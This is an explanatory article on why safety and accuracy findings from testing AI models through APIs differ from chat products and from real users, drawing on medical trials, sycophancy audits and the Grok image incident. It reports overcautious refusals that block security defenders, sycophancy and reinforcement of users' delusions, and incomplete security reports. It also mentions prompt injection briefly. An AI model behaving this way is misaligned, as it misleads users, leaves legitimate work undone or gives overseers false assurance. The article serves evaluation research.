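Incidents are good evidence that a harm is possible and of how it happens. It doesn't take a control group to show that ticking a box could make a chat appear in Google search results, because anyone could follow the steps and find the page. Incidents can also reveal rare harms, because they are drawn from far more users than an experiment could include. Suppose a voice mode caused a severe crisis in one user out of 10,000, perhaps by reinforcing a delusion. A trial with 981 people would have about a 9% chance of including at least one such case, while a product with millions of users would have hundreds.

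The figures need care, though, because reports of an incident often repeat one another. The same number appearing in a news story, a regulator's file and an incident database doesn't amount to three measurements. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) states as fact that Grok made around 3 million "non-consensual" images. The number matches CCDH's estimate, but CCDH's published figures count sexualized images whether or not the person had agreed.

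An incident can't provide a comparison in which only the interface differs. When X restricted Grok, governments were threatening action, newspapers were covering the story and users knew that people were watching, and any of these could have reduced the abuse. A company could separate such causes by randomly assigning users different versions of a control. For a share button, it could show half of them the old checkbox and the other half a plain statement, "Anyone on the internet can read this", then ask both groups who can see the chat. This test would cost little and wouldn't require exposing anyone's conversation.

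Abusive images are harder to study because an experimenter can't ethically let people make them of strangers. Testers can instead send the same requests to each version of a product, using photos of consenting adults. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom planned a related audit of X and Grok for February and March 2026, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Such tests can show which requests each version blocks, but not how many people would think of making those requests. In Grok's case, that number probably depended heavily on the feature being free, public and usable by replying to the photo.

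## The same model tested through an API and through a chat product

The comparison of Grok on X with Grok's own website and app couldn't show whether both ran the same model. Researchers have compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini more systematically by sending identical prompts to each company's API and chat product.

### What lies between the API and the chat window

Suppose a 70-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Before the model receives the question, the product adds its system prompt, which may include an instruction to keep answers short. It may also add her age and earlier health questions from saved memory. A router may pick a cheaper model because the question looks easy, or a slower one because it looks sensitive. The model may use a tool, such as web search. After the model answers, a filter may replace the answer with a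 refusal, and post-processing adds formatting and links.

A researcher who sends the same question through an API with default settings skips most of these steps. The model has no information about the woman's age, so its answer may lack a warning that the app would have given her. But if the app's system prompt requires short answers, the app's answer may be the one that lacks the warning.

Most evaluations use the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent at most 150 chat queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. At that rate, one run of the 28,659 questions in six standard tests would take about 24 days, so they used 858 of them. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) failed to automate the chat products they studied and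 entered every prompt by hand. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that auditors mostly test either a model alone or a finished application from the outside, and neglect the chain of parts in between.

### Instructions, filters and memory

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) studied system prompts that describe the user. They asked six commercial models from 2024 to describe 50 groups of people, such as centrists, to different audiences. Either the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or the user's message ("I am...") identified the audience. For each group, they measured how much the negativity of the description varied with the audience. For five of the six models, it varied more when the system prompt identified the audience. For GPT-4o mini, it varied about equally either way.

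Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest difference. When the system prompt said the user was a socialist, the model wrote that centrists "maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When it said the user was a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lack courage. When users introduced themselves, the socialist and the nationalist got much the same neutral description. Whether this information came from the system prompt or the user also affected how models ranked cases for scarce resources, such as organ transplants.

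However, the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the bias came from the position and how much from that instruction. It does show that a line users never see can change how a model describes other people. Neumann and colleagues add that a model's developer and the companies building on it can each write part of the system prompt without seeing the other parts, so perhaps nobody knows the whole text.

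A filter in a chat product can block an answer regardless of how the model would respond. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, after Microsoft had apparently added a filter for questions about elections. Copilot blocked 93% of prompts about the European Parliament election in English but only 23% in Greek. In a smaller comparison, the English rate fell from 90% to 30% within three months, and the researchers noticed the change only by chance. Copilot has probably changed since, but an API test of the underlying model would miss any filter of this kind.

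Memory makes the same product answer differently for different users. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 800 people to paste 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, using GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now several generations old. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% of the time in people's accounts.

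Those accounts also had system prompts and other product layers, so personalisation may explain only part of the difference. To test personalisation separately, the researchers simulated users by adding a chat history or a personal profile to 514 exam questions sent through the API. Gemini scored lower with these additions than in any run without them. With chat histories added, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer on 23% of the questions that it hadn't given in ten plain runs, though some of those answers might have appeared in further plain runs.

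### Seven systems on nine tests

Wang, Baumann and colleagues measured the combined effect of the layers that users can't switch off. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine sets of questions, on subjects including science, mathematics, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy. They turned off memory and tools, though they could only instruct Gemini not to search the web. They submitted each question through the API and the chat product within seconds of each other, and repeated it five times.

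Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were slightly more consistent between runs. Of the 63 combinations of system and test, 40 scored significantly higher through the API and two scored significantly higher in chat. Both of those involved GPT 5.3 Instant, on the social bias test and on a test of completing everyday scenarios.

The biggest gaps were on the sycophancy test, which uses posts from people asking whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post has a second version in which the poster is clearly at fault. A model fails if it sides with the poster in both versions, so a higher score means less sycophancy.

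| System | API | API with published system prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | not tested | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6% | not tested | 78.8% |

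Claude Haiku 4.5's gap of 28.4 points was the largest in the audit. The average gap is about 2.3 points without the sycophancy test, compared with 3.4 across all nine tests.

The seven systems also ranked differently through the API than in chat. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. Part of the difference is noise. On the mathematics test, every system scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, so tiny differences decided the order, and the correlation was only 0.07. On a factual test with API scores from 14% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. But on sycophancy it was only 0.50, even though the API scores spanned 19 points. GPT 5.3 Instant came last of the seven through the API and third in chat.

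The paper likens using the chat product to "downgrading a full model version". This is misleading because, through the API, the newer of the two versions it compares, GPT 5.4 Instant, scored 1.3 points lower on average than GPT 5.3 Instant. The two versions' scores differed by 4.5 points on a typical test, sometimes in favor of the older one and sometimes the newer, which is about as much as GPT 5.4 Thinking's scores differed between the API and chat.

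Adding system prompts to the API requests didn't close the gaps, though hidden prompts are an obvious possible cause of them. The researchers tested this on five systems, using publicly circulated versions of the prompts. They report that the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 comparisons in the paper's table average 3.8 points before the prompts were added and 4.2 after, so the researchers must have calculated their figures differently.

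System prompts can change scores substantially. On the sycophancy test, the published prompt lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's score by 30 points, to well below its chat score, and raised Claude Opus 4.6's score even though its chat score was lower. The published prompts may be incomplete or out of date, as the researchers acknowledge, so the prompts the chat products actually use could still cause much of the gap.

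Changing the API's sampling settings and reasoning budget made little difference to accuracy, but the researchers tried this only on the social bias and scenario tests, where the gaps between the API and chat were fairly small. They didn't try it on sycophancy, or on the test of working out what a sentence refers to, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in chat.

### Long conversations about delusions

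Single-question tests can't show what happens when someone discusses a delusion with a chatbot for an hour. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025), half through the API and half through ChatGPT. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who, for example, was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed early signs of mania. Because the user was simulated, the study leaves out failures that come from how real people use a chatbot.

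Two research assistants rated each reply for negative behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. The table shows the average score per turn, which reflects both how often a behaviour occurred and how strong it was.

| Model | Negative, API | Negative, ChatGPT | Positive, API | Positive, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
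| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more in ChatGPT, but with 14 conversations per route, the difference of 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Someone who tested only the API would also have overestimated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Negative behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API but only by about 3.3 in ChatGPT, where most people would have encountered it.

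In ChatGPT, GPT-4o started with much less reinforcement of delusions and less emotional escalation than through the API, but after about turn 15 it behaved similarly in both. A test of three or four turns would have understated ChatGPT's risk to people who had longer conversations.

The researchers also compared their October 2025 API results with those from an August run of the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. The August run was part of an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, so a difference in set-up might have contributed, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two runs. More likely, OpenAI changed what it served under the same API name.

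### Sensitive questions

Lipphardt and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements, on subjects such as religion, politics and crime, to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash during one week in October 2025. Two of the researchers, working together, and two AI judges then assessed whether the API answer or the web answer was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or cautious. The table leaves out statements for which neither answer was more moderated.

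| Judge | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

All the judges found the web versions more restrictive, but they disagreed widely about how often. For ChatGPT, the difference was two statements according to the researchers and 73 according to Claude Haiku 4.5. A difference of two could easily be due to chance. A separate classifier, which rated each answer by itself, labelled 86% of ChatGPT's web answers as moderated and 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, it labelled fewer web answers (78%) than API answers (89%) as moderated. The paper's conclusion that the web versions are consistently more restrictive is therefore too strong.

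Answer length is clearer evidence that the API and web routes differ, because it can be measured without a judge. Gemini's API answers were 34% longer than its web answers, while ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers. Part of any difference may come from the experiment itself, because the researchers put a short instruction ("You are an expert at responding to statements") in the system prompt for the API but at the start of the user's message on the web.

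A more restrictive interface isn't always safer. Refusing to explain how to kill a politician may prevent harm, but Gemini's web version also put prominent warnings on its answer to a question about depictions of the prophet, while the API answered the question with detailed history.

### Why no fixed correction works

Subtracting 3.4 points from a model's API score does not reliably predict its score in the chat product. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the sycophancy test, this gives 69.2%, but the chat score was 44.2%. For GPT 5.3 Instant on the social bias test, it gives 88.1%, but the chat score was 93.9%, higher than the API score.

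A separate correction for each kind of risk wouldn't work either. In the 2026 audit, six of the seven systems were more sycophantic in chat than through the API, but in the conversations about delusions, GPT-4o was slightly less sycophantic in chat. The models and tests differed, but an evaluator can't know in advance which pattern a new model will follow. A correction measured in August could also have been wrong by October, as GPT-5's API results show. Anyone who wants to know how a chat product behaves has to test that product, and should report the date and settings with the result.

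### Which model answered

All three audits are limited because outsiders can't confirm that the API and the chat product used the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved version of the trained model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues matched each chat product to an API model by its name and the company's documentation. For GPT-5, OpenAI said that the API name "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". Kirgis and colleagues note that the two could still differ in fine-tuning, safety filters or the numerical precision of the model's weights. ChatGPT could also route sensitive conversations to a different model, and they found no sign that the API did this.

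The cause of a worse answer makes no difference to the user who gets it, but it matters for fixing the problem and interpreting the audits. If the chat product used a different checkpoint of Claude Haiku 4.5 than the API, the 28-point gap might be a difference between two models. If both used the same checkpoint, the gap must come from the product layer or from how the company runs the model.

A company could settle this by giving auditors a verifiable identifier for the checkpoint behind each answer, along with a record of any routing or filtering. Auditors would also need to switch the layers on one at a time. They could run the sycophancy test on the bare checkpoint, then add the real system prompt, the router, and the filters in turn to see when the score fell. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for an API that reproduces the chat product as closely as possible. This would make large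 tests affordable but wouldn't by itself show which layer caused a difference.

Testing memory would also require realistic users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to give researchers anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution, and to explain how personalisation works. Researchers could then run a safety test across hundreds of typical histories without reading anyone's private chats.

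## A model tested alone and a model used by people

If researchers write the prompts, a test leaves out the user, even if it reproduces a chat product exactly. A researcher usually pastes in a complete question and scores the whole answer. A user with a sudden headache may not think to mention a stiff neck, and may remember only one of the three causes the chatbot suggests.

### Ten medical scenarios

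Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten written scenarios, each describing a person's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants' answers about conditions counted as correct if they named at least one on that list.

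Three groups each used a different 2024 model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the website of the NHS, Britain's health service. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions to the models with no participant involved.

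| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

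The control group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. If about a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

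A patient's safety depends more on going to the right place for care than on naming the disease, so the experiment is stronger evidence that these models failed to help people than that they endangered them. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between the models and their users, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a relevant one, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models also named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when tested alone, which list length can explain only if their lists were shorter in conversation.

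### Where the right answers were lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone and in about 69% in conversation with people. One reason for the drop is that people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person began by giving only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

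*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks start after someone has already turned the patient's complaint into a usable description. In a clinic, that is part of the doctor's job. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

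The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One reply correctly recommended emergency care, while the other recommended lying down in a dark room. In one conversation, a model gave a participant in the UK both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss was larger. At most about half of the people whose model named a relevant condition included one in their answer, and that assumes every successful participant got the condition from the model. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. One person explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

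Ignoring a correct suggestion is underreliance, but encouraging users to trust the model in general wouldn't have solved this, since most of its suggestions were wrong. The reliance measures don't capture the first loss. The error formula in the first section treats the model's accuracy as fixed, but here it depended partly on what the user typed. An evaluator who put 94.9% into that formula would underestimate the risk even before considering whether anyone accepted the answer.

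Exam scores did not predict either loss. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition, and the two measures were largely uncorrelated.

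### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

Medical scenarios and exam questions differ in content, which could explain part of that mismatch. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) removed this difference by giving people and models the same 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics or moral judgement, some alone and others with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Those with the chatbot had to send it at least one message but could ask anything.

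Benchmarks often make a model answer with a single letter. In one study, scores from this method differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. When the model could answer in its own words, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the gap came from the test format, so a better test could remove that half without involving people.

GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when both answered alone in free text. When people used the models, the difference was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they tried the question themselves first. A company that compared only the models' own scores would overestimate how much its users would gain from the stronger one.

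Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the person asks the question almost word for word, the model answers and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues also examined over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o had got right in all 50 attempts alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of them. In 43% it gave no clear answer and in 21% a wrong one. Often the person had asked a related but different question, for example by omitting a fact needed to solve a maths problem. (Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these shares are approximate.)

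In most of these failures, the person hadn't received a right answer, while many of the medical participants had received one and didn't use it. The difference may be because a maths question usually produces one answer to copy, but a conversation about symptoms produces several conditions to choose from.

People using a model were sometimes more accurate than the model alone. With Llama, they were more accurate on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, the shares were 15% and 57%. Among people who tried a question first, the chatbot helped correct 54% of wrong answers, and only 10% of right answers became wrong. This looks much better than the medical result, but the comparison is easier because participants in *ChatBench* had no other help when they worked alone, whereas Bean and colleagues' control group could search the web.

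### Compared with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

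People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The first figure may overstate the benefit because there were signs of publication bias. The second depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

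Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people did different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overriding a model becomes more likely to do harm as models become better than their users at a task, unless the interface helps people judge the model's answers.

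Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its output significantly changed how well people and the AI performed together. The researchers suggest studying these features less, but that goes too far. The analysis partly compares experiments with different tasks and participants, and an average effect near zero could result from some displays helping and others harming. The randomized experiments in the earlier sections are better evidence about a particular display.

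*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed all 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found one possible reason they were mixed. When participants also learned whether their answers were right, explanations were associated with better performance than either the person or the AI achieved alone. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with worse performance than the better of the two achieved alone. The association could have other causes, so the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, or get it days later from a doctor.

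The effect also depended on the type of task. Combining people with AI reduced performance on decisions (*g* = −0.27) and may have improved it on creative work such as writing (*g* = 0.19, which could be chance). Most of the experiments involved decisions, and nearly all of them left the final choice to a person.

A patient can't use "the AI alone", because someone has to describe the symptoms. The 94.9% figure measures what the models could do with a complete description, but whether a chatbot makes people safer depends on how it compares with what they would have used instead.

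### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have another model play the user, as Kimi K2 did in the conversations about delusions. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results also varied much less than people's. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated patients' scores for naming conditions showed no relationship to people's scores on the same scenarios.

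When Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on real conversations, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. Before training, the simulator's main fault was that it didn't reproduce human mistakes. But for Llama, testing the model alone with free-text answers already gave a correlation of 0.61, so the trained simulator added little.

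Newer comparisons found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports results from a standard test of customer-service agents with 451 people and 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and showed too little frustration, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which included participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o didn't accurately simulate 30 participants, though they present this as a case study rather than a judgment on the method.

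Researchers still use simulated patients with current models. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluated emergency triage tools with GPT-5.2 playing a patient whose answers came from a structured case record. Such tests can quickly show whether a tool asks useful questions, but not how many real patients would misunderstand a question or forget a symptom.

### Newer models and health products

No published experiment appears to have repeated Bean and colleagues' user test with models from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known whether the gap between the model's score and its users' scores has narrowed. The researchers thought better models might help users more or might only widen the gap.

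Most of the newer results come from testing models without users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized all five emergencies in a set of ten invented cases, while the NHS's online symptom checker underestimated the urgency of one. Five emergencies are too few to establish that the newer models are safer.

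OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, from University of Nebraska Medical Center, tested it on 60 written cases, whose details were varied to get 960 responses. According to the abstract, it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for 52% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test made the product choose from four options and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use it. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.2, and attribute the failures to the format.

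If they are right, an exam format can make a health chatbot look worse than it is. In the 2024 experiment, however, exam questions made the models look better than they were with users. Replacing an exam question with a natural-sounding message still doesn't show how patients would do, because the researcher decides which symptoms to include.

A much larger experiment with people may provide some of the missing evidence. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registration of a trial that finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, but it gives no results. Participants diagnosed a written case, consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine, and then diagnosed it again.

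### Testing a different interface

The table of medical results gives a rough estimate of how much a better interface could help. If people had given the models complete information but still used relevant suggestions at most half of the time, about 47% would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same as the control group. If they had instead used every relevant suggestion but described their symptoms no better, the figure would have been about 69%. An interface that only asks better questions might therefore improve results less than one that also helps people choose among the answers.

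This arithmetic doesn't show that either change would work. Bean and colleagues varied the model but kept the chat window the same. Chang and colleagues varied whether people answered first, but not how the chatbot presented its answers. Both teams traced the failures to the exchange between person and model, but people might also struggle with a redesigned screen.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* suggests that giving the model complete information helps. Students who had to enter the whole case into GPT-4o with a standard prompt chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without the model. However, medical students are better prepared than the public to judge a list of diagnoses. The trial also can't show how much the standard prompt contributed, because no group used GPT-4o freely.

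Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared two interfaces to the same symptom checker over 116,890 completed sessions. One was a questionnaire, and the other used a language model to turn free text into symptoms for the same diagnostic program.

| Measure | Questionnaire | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that people finished | 73% | 54% |
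| Median symptoms and risk factors collected | 32 | 36 |
| Median duration | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| Answered the follow-up survey | 5.9% | 31.2% |
| Intended to follow advice to go to an emergency room | 10.5% | 23.7% |

The chat collected slightly more information, partly because it included an extra open question, but more people gave up before getting any advice. The last row covers only people who answered the survey. Users chose their own interface, so more motivated people may have picked the chat. The researchers work for Infermedica, which makes both versions, and they didn't measure whether users ended up with the right care. Even among chat users, over three quarters of those advised to go to an emergency room didn't say they would follow the advice.

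Researchers could run a randomized version of this comparison with Bean and colleagues' ten scenarios. One group would get the original chat window, a second would get a chatbot that asks about missing symptoms before it answers, and a third would get a chatbot that does the same and ends with a short ranked list of conditions and one recommended level of care. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) used a similar design, giving three groups the same screens in Google's health app and changing only the system prompt.

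## Which model-level safety findings carry over to products

Experiments with people can take months, so anyone evaluating a product would like to reuse tests of the model inside it. Sometimes this works. If a model can write working malware in a test, a product built on it may be able to do so too. But a model that refuses to write malware in a test may write it in a product with a different system prompt.

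### The dispute over safety as a model property

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone, because harm depends on context, which the model often lacks. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that safeguards sometimes make sense in the model and sometimes in the product or its setting, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

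Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than the titles suggest. They don't call safety training useless, and they accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. O'Keefe's claim is about where to put safeguards, while theirs is mainly about what a test of a model can establish. Both claims can be right, because training a model to refuse a request can reduce harm in many products even though no test of that model can show that all those products are safe.

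*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes three places to limit what a model does: its training data, its internal weights and the system around it. Limits in the data or weights stay with the model when another company builds on it, unless that company's changes weaken them. A filter in the original developer's app does not carry over to the new product, which is a good reason to put some safeguards inside the model.

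Phishing strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write such emails would also refuse to write ordinary marketing, so the essay recommends relying mainly on defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked sites. The argument is weaker when someone asks an agent to build the fake login page, write the email and send it, because the model then has the whole scheme in its context and could refuse. A careful attacker could still divide the work between several accounts.

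Suppose a woman who takes insulin asks a chatbot how to lose weight, and it suggests skipping breakfast and lunch. Skipping both meals would be safe for many healthy adults, but it could make her blood sugar dangerously low. The model has no information about her insulin use unless she mentions it or the product supplies her health records. Training the model to ask about medication before it recommends fasting would help in every product, as O'Keefe's position implies.

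Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on bad medical advice from their argument and say that studying models makes sense for such harms. They concede too much, because although a model's error rate matters, people in the medical trial did far worse than the models they used, and the same medical advice can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context therefore applies to honest users as well as criminals.

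### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares AI testing with traditional safety engineering. It distinguishes upstream safety, which concerns a model in general, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon, from downstream safety, which concerns a particular system in its setting. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomous functions before they start work.

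Engineers sometimes try to analyse a part before they know where it will go. One of the paper's authors advised on an electric motor that might go on each wheel of a car, on the rear axle only, or in some other arrangement. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has many more possible uses than a motor, so a general test can cover only a small fraction of them.

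The setting also determines how much a given failure rate matters. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million operations, while jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) can succeed in tens of percent of attempts. A jailbreak does much more damage if the model can send payments than if it can only reword museum labels.

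### Conditions for transfer

In *The Illusion of Evaluation* (November 2026), Palia, Gully and Brooks, three Microsoft employees, argue that a product can have the same tendency as its underlying model but show it at a different rate from the one measured in the model. They draw on professional experience and 12 illustrative products, not on an experiment. The table applies this idea to five common findings.

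| Finding about the model | Carries over if | What could break the inference | Resulting estimate of the product's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do a dangerous task | Users can get at the same ability | Filters, missing tools, users without the skill or equipment | Too high |
| It refuses a dangerous request | The safeguard is still there and recognizes the request | Further training, a new system prompt, a task split into innocent parts | Usually too low |
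| It answers accurately | Users describe the problem fully and use the answer well | Vague questions, instructions to be brief, ignored advice | Usually too low, but too high if the product adds good sources |
| It flatters users | The instructions, memory and conversations are similar | A companion persona, saved opinions, longer conversations | Too high or too low |
| It misleads few users | The screen, the errors and the users are similar | A more persuasive display, rarer errors, more vulnerable users | Too low in these cases, but too high if the new screen makes checking easier |

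Permissions can determine whether a model's dangerous tendency does damage. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in a document, and some models obey them. Palia and colleagues explain that a low success rate for this attack in a model test doesn't establish that an assistant will keep secrets safe if it can search a company's files and send email. But an assistant with strict access controls might follow the hidden instructions and have no secrets to send.

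In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that many safeguards in apps such as ChatGPT and Claude may be absent when a developer uses the same model through an API. They found little or no published research on how widely or how well developers add their own. A refusal rate measured in ChatGPT could therefore overstate the safety of another company's product built on the same model. If the product adds an effective filter, testing the model through the API would understate its safety.

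A refusal that carries over to a product can still harm honest users. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* warns that safeguards have become more restrictive as models have got better at hacking, and can block security teams that are defending their own networks. Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products, but the problem is the same as with phishing, where attack and defence can look alike in a single prompt.

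Accurate answers don't guarantee a safe result. In one of Palia and colleagues' examples, a security assistant correctly summarizes the scans it ran but never scanned the most important machines. The summary would pass an accuracy test, and the company would think it was protected.

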